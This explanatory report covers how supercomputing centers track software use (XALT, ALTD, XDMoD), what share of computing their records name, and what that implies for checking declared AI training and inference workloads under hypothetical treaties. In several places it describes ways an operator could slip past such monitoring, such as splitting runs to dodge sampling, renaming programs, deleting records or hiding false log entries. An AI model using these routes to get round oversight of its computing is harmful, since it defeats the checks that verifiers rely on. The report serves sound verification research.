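# Software usage tracking at supercomputing centers as a precedent for workload declarations

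## What supercomputing centers record, and what a workload declaration is

Supercomputing centers run large shared computers for researchers and record what those computers do. Software usage tracking is the part of this record-keeping that identifies programs. For each piece of work, the center logs which program ran and which ready-made code it used. Centers use these records to report to their funders, plan purchases and divide up computing time. A workload declaration is a newer idea, from proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence. Under such an agreement, which is still hypothetical, the party that runs a data center would state what work its chips do, and an outside party would check the statement. Some supercomputing centers have tracked software since about 2010, so their experience provides evidence of how well anyone can identify the work a large computer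 does.

### One job, from request to record

Stampede3, a supercomputer at the University of Texas at Austin, is a convenient example. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) runs it with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It has about 1,900 nodes, each a separate computer with dozens of processor cores. Twenty-four of the nodes also have four Nvidia H100s each, which are graphics processors (GPUs) widely used for AI.

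A researcher who wants time on Stampede3 needs an allocation, which is computing time granted to a project for a stated purpose. Projects apply through an NSF program called ACCESS. Most receive credits, up to 400,000 for the smallest grade of project and 3 million for the third smallest, and exchange them for time on a particular machine. According to ACCESS's *Use credits*, researchers get half the credits at the start and the rest after they submit a progress report. One credit covers roughly one hour on one processor core, but an hour on a GPU takes more credits.

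The program file that a job runs is its executable. Most executables load libraries, which are files of ready-made code for common tasks such as linear algebra. TACC installs many packages centrally and offers them as software modules. According to TACC's *Stampede3 User Guide*, loading a module changes the user's settings so that the system finds the chosen version of a package. Some of these packages are community codes, which are widely shared scientific programs with known names, such as GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Users may also build programs in their own accounts. Custom code is a program that users write or build for themselves and that is not on any list of known programs.

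The researcher then writes a short script and submits it to the center's machine as a job, which is a request for computing. The opening lines state how many nodes the job needs, for how long, in which queue and which project to charge. The remaining lines are commands chosen by the user, which can start one program, several in a row or several side by side. The scheduler (Slurm on Stampede3) uses the opening lines to queue the job, assign it to nodes and log the time, none of which requires information about what the commands compute.

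TACC charges the job in service units, its measure of computing time adjusted for the type of machine:

service units = nodes × max(hours, 0.25) × rate

The rate is 1 for the oldest type of node and 4 for an H100 node, and TACC adjusts rates with supply and demand. TACC charges 2 units for a five-minute job on four nodes at a rate of 2, because it charges every job for at least 15 minutes. It charges 768 units for the largest job the H100 queue accepts, which is four nodes for 48 hours. TACC gives each node to one user at a time and charges for the whole node, even if most of its chips are idle. The charge therefore measures how much of the machine a job occupied, and can considerably overstate how much calculation the job performed.

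Afterwards, an entry remains in the scheduler's database. The manual page for *sacct*, the SchedMD command that displays these entries, lists more than a hundred fields, including the user, account, nodes, elapsed time and energy consumed. None is reserved for the executable. The job name field can contain anything the user chooses. Slurm can also store the job script if the center has enabled that option.

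### Three kinds of record

The scheduler's entry is an accounting record of who used how much of the machine and for how long. The center bases its charges on this record, so it has good reason to keep it complete.

A software record identifies the executable that ran and the libraries it loaded. Centers collect it with a tracker, such as XALT, which TACC uses. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's first machine from the manufacturer Cray, installed in 2005, logged the full command that launched each program, including the executable name. A later Cray model had a different operating system and no such log. *Recent enhancements to the Automatic Library Tracking Database infrastructure*, by Robinson and Stringfellow, reports that staff could no longer easily determine how often a given application had run in the past month. The center put a tracker into production in 2011 so that staff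 could answer such questions again.

The performance record describes how the machine behaved while the job ran. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) studied NSF machines on which a small program on each node took readings every ten minutes, as well as just before and after each job. The readings covered processor time, memory in use, and traffic to disks and between nodes. Such readings don't include the name of the program the job ran, but they may be enough to identify it if it has a signature, meaning a characteristic pattern of resource use.

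A center can have one of these records without the others. Simakov and colleagues had accounting data for almost all of the NSF's production machines between 2011 and 2017, but performance data for only eight. They combined the sources using XDMoD, which joins the three kinds of record for each job.

### Who reads the records

Funders want to know where the computing time went, and they can learn a lot from accounting records alone. NSF reviewers awarded 13,226 allocations between July 2011 and December 2016, and researchers never used 4,688 of them, more than a third. Most of the unused allocations were small, and Simakov and colleagues found that researchers used 89% of all the computing time they had received.

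Centers about to buy a machine need to know what it will run. NERSC, the main computing facility of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, analyzed its workload in 2013, 2014 and 2018, each time as part of buying a new system, according to its *Benchmarking & Workload Characterization*. NERSC's *Hopper Workload Analysis* says that with over 5,000 users and over 600 applications, the center had to examine its actual workload to choose systems that would perform well across it. Centers can use software and performance records together for this. Simakov and colleagues found, for example, that many of the most heavily used community codes needed less than 2 gigabytes of memory per core, while many custom codes needed substantially more, so a buyer who looked only at the popular community codes would order too little memory for many of the custom ones.

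Support staff have more routine questions. Hadri and Fahey, who worked at a center in Tennessee, counted close to 800 combinations of package, version and build on one machine, Kraken. They wanted to know when to make a newer version the default, which old versions they could delete, which packages wasted money because nobody used them, and who was still running software with known bugs. They also wanted to know who used software that the NSF or the Department of Energy had paid for.

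Another use comes closest to checking a declaration. Robinson and Stringfellow list, among the uses of their tracker, assessing whether researchers use the machines in the way they were given time for. Because an allocation has a stated purpose, the center can compare the work a researcher said they would do with what ran.

Trackers replaced two older methods, staff judgment and user surveys. Staff relied on rules of thumb that Hadri and Fahey describe as neither strictly accurate nor reliable. Survey responses were incomplete, but Robinson and Stringfellow's deeper objection was that surveys "log opinions, and not behaviour". Users often do not know which libraries their programs contain, let alone which versions, so even honest answers can be wrong.

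Counting how often users load each module is also an unreliable measure of software use. Many users load a standard set of modules every time they log in and never use half of them. Others use a centrally installed library by giving the file's location directly instead of loading its module. Module counts can therefore be too high or too low, and they miss custom code altogether. The remedy was to observe programs when users build and launch them.

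### Workload declarations

In an AI agreement, the operator is the party that runs the computers, and a declaration is its statement to an outside party of what work those computers did or will do. The verifier is the party that checks the declaration. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator states what work a GPU runs, and the verifier, who does not trust the statement, must check that the GPU runs nothing else.

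The labels that matter most in such a declaration are training and inference. Training means building or changing an AI model. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers. In each of many training steps, the computer runs examples through the model, measures the error and changes the numbers slightly to reduce it. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips and can last for months. Inference means running a finished model. The numbers stay fixed while, for example, a language model generates a reply to a user's prompt piece by piece. An agreement might forbid very large training runs but allow inference, so that people could keep using existing models while nobody built a more powerful one.

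These labels describe what a program is doing, such as "training", whereas the labels that centers collect name the program, such as "GROMACS". Kimpson's experiments used one small language model, written with the neural-network library PyTorch, for both the training and the inference workloads. A software record containing only the library's name would look the same for either.

### True labels and full coverage

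For any set of labels, whether from a tracker or an operator, we can ask whether each label is true and how much of the computing is labeled. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The verifier has to establish that declared uses took place as claimed and obey the rules, and separately that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. Software tracking doesn't help with hidden data centers, since a tracker works only on machines where somebody has installed it.

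The accuracy of a center's labels doesn't indicate how much of its workload they cover, or vice versa. A center might identify GROMACS without error and still not know what half of its machine was running. Or it might require every user to fill in a form, which would give it a label for every job but no assurance that any of them was correct.

For the second question, jobs fall into three groups. A job is named if the center's software recognized its program, unmatched if the center recorded the program but could not recognize it, and unrecorded if no record of the program exists. Coverage is the share of all computing done by named jobs. The accounting record supplies the total, which can be measured in jobs or in computing time. On the NSF machines, two groups of fields in neuroscience and biology submitted over half of all jobs, mostly small ones, while molecular biosciences, physics and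 materials research consumed half of the computing time. A tracker that recognized only the programs used by one of these sets of fields would have very different coverage by jobs and by time.

For an AI agreement, the unit has to be computing time, because the danger is what somebody could do with the unexplained part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. For example, a data center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain, which is what 500 chips produce running nonstop for a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on the size of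 training run that the agreement forbids. It also depends on how many other sites have a similar remainder, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several data centers.

### Who owns the machine

A supercomputing center owns the machines on which it monitors its users. TACC decides who may log in, runs the scheduler and controls the software on every node, so it can install a tracker without anyone's consent. Users control only their own accounts, but they could still make tracking harder, for instance by giving their executables meaningless names. Robinson and Stringfellow found that the vast majority choose descriptive names and that users of community codes rarely change the default. Users with no reason to hide what they run would probably do this anyway, so the finding is weak evidence of how users with such a reason would behave.

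Under a treaty, the verifier would be monitoring the operator of the machines, who would control the scheduler, the tracker and the database where both store their results. The operator could alter an entry before the verifier saw it. The operator might be a government, and Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts at evasion come from well-resourced states. Kimpson therefore assumes that the operator controls all the software on the GPU and that the verifier has only a probe on the power supply, which the operator cannot touch. Kimpson points out that earlier studies, which identified programs on supercomputers from their power use, assumed the operator was not trying to hide anything.

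The verifier would also see less than a center's staff, who can look up any user's job. AI models and the code behind them are secrets that operators, and some governments, would not show to a rival. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a monitoring device that would give the verifier only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the data center. The operator would keep the data and have to produce it for a secure checking facility on demand.

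Supercomputing has one partial precedent for an outside check, XDMoD. Its developers first built it to give the NSF's computing program an independent audit, but its figures come from the centers' own schedulers and nodes, so the audit is only as reliable as the logs the centers supply.

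## How tracking software records and names a job

The software labels in XDMoD begin as file paths that a tracker records when users build or run their programs. In 2011, the Swiss center put into production the Automatic Library Tracking Database (ALTD), a tracker that staff at the Tennessee center had developed. XALT still uses ALTD's basic design.

### From ALTD and Lariat to XALT

ALTD relied on two programs that users of a Cray machine normally had to go through. The linker, ld, performs the last step in building an executable by joining the user's compiled code to the libraries it needs. The job launcher, called aprun on Cray machines, starts the executable on the nodes. *Software Usage on Cray Systems across Three Centers (NICS, ORNL and CSCS)* (Hadri, Fahey et al., 2012) describes how ALTD put a wrapper around each, a script that does extra work and then calls the real program. The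 linker's wrapper gave every build a tag number, wrote the tag into the executable and saved the list of libraries. The launcher's wrapper read the tag back and stored it with the file path, user, date and job number.

Entries from the Kraken supercomputer in April 2010 show two users each running a file called vasp_vtst.x from their own directories. Both files had the same tag, so staff could tell that the users were running the same build, which the paths alone would not prove. Many users run programs that somebody else built. In 2011, about 6% of active users on Kraken and 18% on the Swiss machine Rosa had never compiled anything.

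TACC had its own tracker, Lariat, which recorded the path of the main parallel program in each job. Mark Fahey, from the ALTD team, and Robert McLay of TACC then led development of XALT, which *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) calls the continuation of ALTD. TACC's *XALT* cites a 2014 paper for the tool's founding description.

The first version of XALT also wrapped the linker and the launcher. It recorded only programs that use MPI, the Message Passing Interface, a standard way for a parallel program to divide itself into numbered tasks that exchange messages. Centers use various launchers, and McLay, Fahey and Budiardja (2017) wrote in *XALT* that correct wrappers for them "were a nightmare". XALT 2 needs no launcher wrapper, because Linux itself loads XALT's code into each program as it starts. This change also let XALT record programs that don't use MPI.

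McLay announced version 3.2.1 on the XALT mailing list in October 2025, two days before he retired. In 2026 the project's documentation still advertised monthly user meetings. Some centers run older versions. Purdue RCAC's *Software* page lists version 1.1.2 on the clusters Bell and Gilbreth and 2.10.45 on Anvil, while ACCESS's *Xalt version 3.0.1* lists that version on Jetstream2 in Indiana. Two centers that report using XALT may therefore have quite different records, and a center that still relies on version 1 would have no record of an ordinary Python script.

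### Building a program

A center turns XALT on with a software module that sets several environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit from the session in which the user starts them. According to XALT's installation guide, one variable makes the compiler find XALT's version of the linker, ld, before the real one. Another, LD_PRELOAD, gives the location of a library to load into every program.

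When a user compiles a program, the compiler calls XALT's ld script. The script adds a watermark, a small block of data that identifies the build, and then calls the real linker to produce the executable. It also writes a link record, which describes the build and lists the libraries it used.

A list of library files is hard to read, so XALT can use a map from file paths to module names. TACC's module software produces the map by going through every module the center has installed. In an example from McLay and colleagues, the map identifies a long path ending in libhdf5.so.9 as version 1.8.14 of the parallel HDF5 library, built with a particular Intel compiler.

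XALT can also record which functions a program takes from the center's libraries, but it has to link the program twice to do this. The result shows that the executable contains a function, but not whether the function ever ran.

### Running it

Linux executables contain a list of functions to run before the program's own code begins and another list to run after it ends. If LD_PRELOAD points to XALT's library, Linux loads that library into every dynamically linked program (one that loads its libraries when it starts). One XALT function then runs before the program's own code and another runs after it. The executable file doesn't change, so this works even for programs without a watermark. XALT's overview demonstrates the method on a program that only prints "Hello World!". With a small library preloaded, the same file prints an extra line before the greeting and another after it.

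XALT's opening function runs through a series of tests and drops the program at the first failure. According to XALT's design notes, the tests include:

- whether tracking is on
- whether this is task 0 of an MPI program, or a program without MPI
- whether the node is one that the center wants to track
- whether the center records this type of program
- whether the path of the executable passes the center's filter

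XALT writes a start record immediately for a large MPI program that passes. For other programs, it normally waits until the program finishes and then may write an end record, which includes the run time. To create either record, XALT starts a helper program that reads the command line, the environment variables and the files where Linux describes running processes.

According to *SIREN* (2025), a paper that describes a newer tracker, XALT collects information about the process, the loaded modules, the libraries, any imported packages and a hash of the executable. Unlike the executable's path, the hash stays the same if a user renames the file, because it depends only on the file's contents.

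XALT then sends the record to the center, either through the system log or as a file that the center collects later. XALT runs with the user's permissions, so the user being tracked owns the file and can delete it before the center collects it. McLay explained on the mailing list in September 2025 that only the user or an administrator could delete such a file. McLay suggested the system log to a center that was having trouble with file permissions.

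### Filters and sampling

XALT can record every program that runs on a cluster, but this produces too much data, so centers choose what to leave out. By 2017, one table of environment variables in an XALT database had 2.1 billion rows and took up about 200 gigabytes.

Centers choose which runs to record partly by location. XALT's *Creating a config.py file for your site* explains that they typically record runs only on compute nodes, which do the main work, and not on the login nodes where users prepare their jobs. Each center also writes a list of path patterns marked KEEP, SKIP or PKGS, the last for languages such as Python whose packages XALT can record. XALT follows the first pattern that matches a program's path. TACC keeps a few system commands, such as the one for copying files, and skips most others. It also skips compilers.

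Centers can also sample. TACC gives each run a chance of being in the records that depends on how long it lasts and how many MPI tasks it has:

| Type of run | Under 15 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No MPI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | always |
| MPI, up to 127 tasks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | always | always |
| MPI, 128 tasks or more | always | always | always | always |

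These odds suit a center that wants statistics. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a record, the center can count each record as 10,000 runs and reasonably estimate the total for a popular program. But if one user runs a non-MPI program 1,000 times for 20 minutes each, or 333 hours in total, the chance that XALT records none of it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. A verifier who needs an explanation for each block of computing time could not use such records. An operator could also divide a long computation into short runs to avoid being recorded.

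A center can discard an XALT record before it reaches the database. Recent versions of XALT let centers set the percentage of records to keep, including zero, for any path pattern.

### Python packages, containers and GPUs

Python programs are hard to track because the executable is always the Python interpreter, which runs whatever script it is given. The useful information is in the script and the packages it imports. Thomas, Stephey and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer*, found that more than 30% of users on NERSC's Cori machine used Python. Searching job scripts for the word "python" was unreliable because users often run a script by its own name. At that time, XALT could detect packages that contained compiled code but not those written purely in Python.

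NERSC therefore built its own tool, Customs. Python looks for a file called sitecustomize when it starts, and NERSC supplied one that schedules a check for when the script ends. The check reads the interpreter's list of imported packages and reports any that are among about 50 of interest to NERSC. It also reports the path of the script, the job number and the number of nodes. NERSC ran test scripts a few dozen times a day to see whether reports were getting lost on the way to the database, and found no losses between October 2020 and May 2021.

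XALT now has a separate method for recording packages used in Python, R and MATLAB. It notes them in a temporary directory while the script runs and collects the notes when it writes the end record. *Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer* (Papka, Vishwanath and Simini, 2025) measured the delay this adds on Argonne National Laboratory's Polaris supercomputer. XALT increased the time to import one package from 1.50 to 1.74 seconds. For 95 packages, the average rose from about 13 to 19 seconds, although those timings varied a lot. These delays are negligible for a job that runs for hours.

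Centers can filter packages too, and a careless filter could remove the ones that matter most for AI. XALT's configuration page includes an example that skips every Python package stored under /home, where many systems keep users' own files. Papka and colleagues found that most libraries on Polaris came from home directories, and that users of PyTorch, the neural-network library, mostly installed it in their own environments. If a center copied the example filter and its users did the same, its records would omit many copies of PyTorch.

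Containers cause a different problem because they package a program with its own copies of system libraries, and XALT's library may not work with those copies. According to its release notes, XALT added support for Apptainer containers, a common type on supercomputers, in version 3.2. XALT builds a special copy of its library for these containers, and the center has to add a line to its module file so that they load that copy.

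Conda, a tool that lets users install their own Python and packages, can cause a similar conflict. In September 2025, Brian Toonen of Argonne reported trouble with Conda environments that contained a newer version of the cryptography library OpenSSL than the one XALT was built against. He tried loading XALT's libraries separately from the user's, but wrote in October that the experiment "was ultimately a bust". XALT appeared to need OpenSSL only to calculate hashes, so he suggested putting the hashing code inside XALT.

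GPU tracking in XALT is optional, and the sample module file leaves it off. According to XALT's configuration guide, centers that want it need to build XALT with Nvidia's monitoring software and switch on accounting on each GPU after every reboot. XALT can then detect whether a program used a GPU, but not what it calculated there.

### Documented blind spots

Statically linked programs contain all their libraries in the executable file, so Linux doesn't load any libraries for them at startup, including XALT's. XALT can still track a static program if the user built it with XALT's ld, because the linker then puts the tracking code in the executable. XALT cannot record a static program that the user built elsewhere and copied to the machine.

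The linker wrapper can also miss programs if the compiler calls a linker that the wrapper doesn't handle. In 2011, staff found that ALTD was missing every program built with Cray's own compiler, because that compiler used a separate linker. In February 2025, an engineer installing XALT at Mount Sinai in New York could not get it to record a test build, and McLay concluded that the system used a linker called ld.bfd, which XALT didn't recognize. In both cases, the developers provided a fix only after somebody noticed that records were missing.

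For an MPI program, XALT records only task 0, which avoids thousands of duplicate records when every task runs the same executable. McLay and colleagues acknowledge that when a job runs different programs in different tasks, XALT records only the program in task 0. They also note that XALT 2, unlike the version with launcher wrappers, cannot capture a program's exit status, the code that indicates whether it succeeded.

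Crashes leave a larger gap. XALT's closing function runs only if the program ends normally. A process that exits abnormally produces no end record, according to ALCF's *XALT* page for users of Argonne's machines. XALT can try to catch the signal that Linux sends to a failing program, but this feature has been off by default since version 2.10.2. It had worked poorly for MPI programs, partly because XALT ignores failures in any task except task 0.

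Many long simulations run until they reach their time limit and the scheduler stops them. XALT therefore writes a record when a large MPI program starts, so the center at least knows it ran. Under TACC's settings, a program with fewer than 128 MPI tasks leaves no record if the scheduler stops it this way, however long it ran.

In early 2025 the XALT developers discussed using eBPF, a Linux facility for running monitoring code inside the operating system, but they put the idea on hold in May. With eBPF, XALT would not have to load a library into the user's program, so it could avoid some of these problems, including the one with static programs.

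### How XDMoD turns a path into a name

A tracker supplies a path such as /home/user1/bin/namd2, and XDMoD has to identify the program as NAMD, which simulates molecules. Simakov and colleagues describe how they did this for the NSF machines.

XDMoD first looks for a path from Lariat or XALT. If neither has one, it uses TACC_Stats, which takes performance readings on each node every ten minutes. TACC_Stats doesn't identify a job's main program, but it lists the processes running on the nodes, apart from common system ones.

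XDMoD then uses a rule of thumb to identify the job's main program. Linux gives every running process its own ID number, and XDMoD counts how many different IDs appear under each process name. It chooses the name with the most IDs, excluding a list of common commands such as cp (copy) and bash (the command shell). If the readings for a job show 300 IDs for cp, 192 for gmx_mpi and 4 for bash, XDMoD skips cp and chooses gmx_mpi, the usual file name for the parallel version of GROMACS.

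The method usually works because a parallel program starts many copies of itself, while setup steps start few. But it could identify the wrong program if a minor tool that isn't on the ignore list started more processes than the main program. It could also miss a program that started and finished between two readings.

Once it has a path or process name, XDMoD compares it with a reference list of 188 known applications. The list also has categories such as debugging tools. Each entry is a regular expression, a pattern that can match many variations of a piece of text. For example, one pattern could cover both namd2 and namd2_gpu.

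XDMoD names a job if it matches a pattern and labels it "uncategorized", or unmatched, if it doesn't. It labels a job "NA", or unrecorded, only if Lariat, XALT and TACC_Stats all have no data on it. TACC_Stats can therefore provide data for many jobs that XALT missed because of sampling, a crash or static linking, though in less detail.

The comparison uses only text. If the user in the example had renamed gmx_mpi to run7, XDMoD probably wouldn't have matched the job. It would also count any other program named gmx_mpi as GROMACS. A hash of the executable could expose the false name if the center had hashes of genuine copies to compare it with, but the procedure Simakov and colleagues describe doesn't use hashes. XDMoD also assigns only one application to each job, even if the job ran several in a row.

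### A Python script that trains a neural network

Suppose a researcher on Stampede3 has a script, train.py, that trains a small neural network with PyTorch. She has installed Python and PyTorch in her own Conda environment. The job uses one H100 node for 10 hours, and the script runs as a single process without MPI. If TACC ran all the tools described above, they would produce roughly the following:

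| Stage | What it writes down |
|---|---|
| Scheduler | User, project, one H100 node, 10 hours and a job name of her choice. The charge is 40 service units. |
| XALT's linker wrapper | Nothing, because Conda supplied Python already built. |
| XALT's end record | The path and hash of the Python interpreter, the libraries it loaded, the run time and, unless the center has turned this off, the command "python train.py". |
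| XALT's package tracking | PyTorch and other imported packages, unless a filter removes them. |
| XALT's GPU tracking | That the program used a GPU, if the center has enabled this option. |
| TACC_Stats | One or more processes called python, with readings of processor, memory and network use. |
| XDMoD | "Python" if its list has an entry for the interpreter. Otherwise the job is unmatched. |

The hash in XALT's record is the interpreter's, so it would be the same if she had used that interpreter to plot rainfall data. The script's name is a better clue, but she chose it and could have called it plot.py. None of these tools keeps the contents of the script. Even a job script stored by Slurm would contain the command that starts train.py, not the code inside it.

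The package list is more informative, since it suggests that the job involved a neural network, but it doesn't distinguish training from inference. A typical PyTorch training script calls one function that works out how each number in the model contributed to the error and another that adjusts the numbers, while an inference script calls neither. Both scripts import PyTorch, which loads the training functions whether or not the script calls them. XALT's function tracking wouldn't help, because it examines an executable during linking and this interpreter never went through XALT's linker.

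Some packages are stronger evidence of what a job is doing. vLLM, for instance, runs trained language models efficiently, so its presence suggests inference. But developers also use it in training runs where a model learns from answers it has generated.

The record could also disappear altogether. Training scripts often save their progress regularly and run until the time limit, and the researcher then submits another job to continue. If the scheduler stopped train.py at the 48-hour limit, XALT would write no end record and would lose the package list. XALT's configuration page is inconsistent about whether a Python program gets a start record. Without one, XDMoD would have only the process list from TACC_Stats, and could report at most that the job ran "python" for two days on four H100s.

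## How much computing the production records could name

Between 2011 and 2018, several studies measured how much of a supercomputer's work the staff could match to a named program. The results range from 39% to more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from which machines had a tracker and whether the study counted jobs or computing time.

Three of the studies used XDMoD, so their results divide computing into named, unmatched and unrecorded. Simakov and colleagues covered XSEDE, the national network of NSF machines that preceded ACCESS. *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*, by Gallo, White and colleagues, covered Stampede, a TACC machine two generations older than Stampede3. *Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)*, by Jones, White and colleagues (2017), covered a machine at the University of Illinois that the NSF funded for very large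 jobs. It measured computing in node-hours (one node for one hour).

| Machines | Period | Unit | Named | Unmatched | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSEDE | July 2011 to September 2017 | Service units | 39% | 15.6% | about 45% |
| Stampede | 2014 | Jobs over one minute | 57.6% | 14.2% | 28.2% |
| Blue Waters | April 2013 to September 2016 | Node-hours | about 91% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

### Why the shares differ

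Most of XSEDE's unrecorded computing took place on machines that did not yet collect software data for XDMoD. Kraken, for example, accounted for about a quarter of the core-hours that XSEDE granted between July 2011 and December 2016. Its staff ran ALTD, but XDMoD did not use ALTD as a source of program names. Gaps like this are easy to notice, and a center can close them by installing a tracker or sharing its existing records. XDMoD could name the program for 71% of the recorded computing.

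In the XSEDE study's chapter on web portals, Simakov and colleagues give a second, higher figure, writing that they could identify the application for 55% of service units. This is almost exactly the sum of the named 39% and the unmatched 15.6%, so it seems to count any job with a recorded program, whether or not the program was recognized. An operator could likewise report either kind of figure from the same data, so an agreement would have to define what counts as an explained job.

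Gallo and colleagues could name the software used in 969,641 of 1,683,850 Stampede jobs from 2014. Another 238,929 jobs had a recorded program that matched nothing on their list of 121 community codes, often because the file had a generic name such as "main", "data" or "a.out" (the default name many compilers give a program). Later tests suggested that most of these unmatched jobs ran custom code. The remaining 475,280 jobs had no software record.

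Most of those jobs went unrecorded because Lariat only recorded programs that users started with ibrun, TACC's own launch command. TACC's user guide advised against ibrun for interactive sessions, in which a user types commands and waits for the results, and did not recommend it for programs that run on a single core. Many users' programs went unrecorded because they followed this guidance.

Simakov and colleagues examined the performance records of jobs without Lariat data from January 2016 to September 2017. The great majority kept their CPUs busy less than 10% of the time, as one would expect if they were mostly waiting for a user to type. Even without a program name, such a reading puts an upper bound on how much calculation the job could have done. A verifier of AI workloads would need the equivalent reading from the GPUs, because a training run can keep a GPU busy while the CPUs beside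 it do little.

Blue Waters had much better coverage because the program names came from the logs of aprun, the Cray launcher. *Challenges of Workload Analysis on Large HPC Systems* (White, Innus and colleagues, 2017) reports that these logs covered 95% of jobs and 99% of node-hours. XALT's records began in November 2015 and covered only 4% of node-hours from then on.

Even when a log is complete, staff may not recognize the programs in it. White and colleagues could usually identify the software behind about 60% of node-hours at an academic center, compared with 92% on Blue Waters. They attribute the difference mainly to how well the Blue Waters staff knew what their users ran. Blue Waters served only 120 to 130 projects at a time, whereas XSEDE had over 7,000 users. The team also improved the matching, for example by comparing the full path of the executable rather than just its file name.

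The figure for Blue Waters still somewhat overstates how much computing the records could identify. Some jobs used a wrapper, such as a program called scheduler.x, that hid the program doing the work. Others launched more than 10,000 programs each, which overloaded the database, so the team kept the details of at most 100 launches per job. White and colleagues argue that this did no harm, because such jobs typically ran the same command repeatedly with different input. That is a reasonable assumption about scientists, but an operator who knew about the limit could run anything after the hundredth launch without the details being kept.

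The unmatched 7.8% was still about 35 million node-hours, equivalent to 54 days of computing on all 26,864 Blue Waters nodes.

### Jobs and computing time

The shares for Stampede and XSEDE aren't comparable, because one is a share of jobs and the other is a share of computing time. Suppose a center runs 900 jobs that each use one node for six minutes, and 10 jobs that each use 100 nodes for a day. The small jobs use 90 node-hours in total and the large ones use 24,000, so a tracker that recorded only the large jobs would cover about 1% of jobs but 99.6% of computing time.

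Real workloads are almost this uneven. On the Blue Waters nodes without GPUs, the largest 3% of jobs used 90% of the node-hours, and on the GPU nodes the largest 7% did. *2014 NERSC Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2015) reports that 95% of NERSC jobs in 2014 ran for less than an hour.

Coverage therefore depends heavily on whether we count jobs or node-hours. Jones and colleagues had complete ALTD library lists for 25% of Blue Waters jobs in 2014 and 2015, but those jobs used 51% of the node-hours. If we include incomplete lists, the shares rise to 48% of jobs and 82% of node-hours. The share of node-hours is higher in both cases because ALTD was more likely to have data on large jobs.

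The incomplete lists could also mislead. ALTD cut off each list after 4 kilobytes to save space, and the libraries came at the end. NAMD, the most heavily used program on Blue Waters, relies on a library for Fourier transforms, a standard mathematical operation. But only 0.004% of NAMD jobs had a complete list that included such a library, while 85% had a truncated list that didn't show one. Someone using only these records would conclude that NAMD rarely performs Fourier transforms.

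Gallo and colleagues' counts don't measure how much of Stampede's computing time was unrecorded. It was probably less than 28%, since single-core programs and interactive sessions tend to be small. There is also some evidence that coverage improves with the size of a user's allocation. Simakov and colleagues found that researchers with the largest 1% of allocations were more likely than others to run well-known community codes, and less likely to run programs XDMoD couldn't match.

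However, some gaps are larger when measured by computing time instead of number of jobs. In 2014, jobs that ran until they reached their time limit used 70% of NERSC's core-hours. By 2018, their share had fallen to 25% of node-hours, according to *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020). A tracker that writes its record only when a program ends normally, as XALT does for smaller programs, could record most jobs and still miss much of this computing time.

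### Gaps in the accounting records

A center measures coverage against the total in its accounting records. These records are usually more complete than the software records, but XSEDE's central database still had several gaps.

The largest gap by number of jobs involved the Open Science Grid, a network that runs small, independent jobs on computers at many institutions. Before 2015, XSEDE's database severely undercounted these jobs. Once reporting improved, the count came to about 30 million a year. From 2015 to 2017, these jobs outnumbered those on conventional supercomputers by almost ten to one, but the supercomputer jobs used about 100 times as many service units. The database had therefore missed most of XSEDE's jobs, even though its total for computing time was nearly right.

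An allocation doesn't necessarily limit what a project uses. One project on the Open Science Grid exceeded its allocation of 3 million service units by more than 2,000%. Simakov and colleagues thought this was probably because the provider's policies allowed users to overdraw.

Cloud computing caused a different problem. Jetstream, a cloud system at Indiana University, let researchers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware. About 69% of its jobs came through a web portal that reported usage roughly once a day, as one total for each user and project. The service units were correct, but Simakov and colleagues could not tell how many virtual machines had run, how large they were, or when they ran. A verifier looking for a large training run would need these details, because 1,000 chips working together for an hour give the same total as one chip working for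 1,000 hours.

A science gateway is a website where researchers run preset programs without their own account on the supercomputer. The gateway submits all their jobs under one shared account, which can hide who is using the machine. From March 2015, gateways could attach details such as the user's name to each job, but none did so for every job. Between 2011 and 2017, CIPRES, which builds evolutionary trees, supplied these details for 59% of its jobs, and I-TASSER, which predicts protein structures, did so for 4%. Simakov and colleagues' figures for all gateways add up to 2.4 million jobs, about 27% of which had these details.

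This gap affects many people but little computing. In the second quarter of 2017, 12,757 people ran jobs through gateways, compared with about 3,400 researchers a quarter who ran jobs from their own accounts at that time. Gateways used only about 3% of XSEDE's service units. A verifier could probably tolerate missing user names, because an AI agreement would restrict what the chips compute, regardless of who requested it. Missing program names would matter more. Simakov and colleagues could identify the application for only 19% of the gateways' service units, even by the looser standard that gave 55% for XSEDE as a whole.

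Blue Waters had errors in its scheduler logs as well. White and colleagues found jobs that appeared to have run for many months and others with start times in the 1970s. Some entries lacked the account to charge, so the team used the name of the user's group instead. During a scheduler upgrade, the old and new versions gave the same job numbers to different jobs, and some launch records had times that did not fit the jobs they seemed to belong to. These errors were accidental. A verifier working under an agreement would find similar contradictions in an honest operator's logs, so a dishonest operator could pass off a false entry as one of them.

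A simple way to test whether a set of logs is complete is to compare the core-hours it records with what the hardware could have delivered. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC, 2014) did this for its Triolith machine, using logs from 186 nodes from August 17 to September 17, 2014. The programs in the logs accounted for only 75% to 85% of the core-hours the nodes could have delivered by running nonstop. Since Triolith was almost always more than 90% busy, the logs were missing at least 5% to 15% of the machine's capacity.

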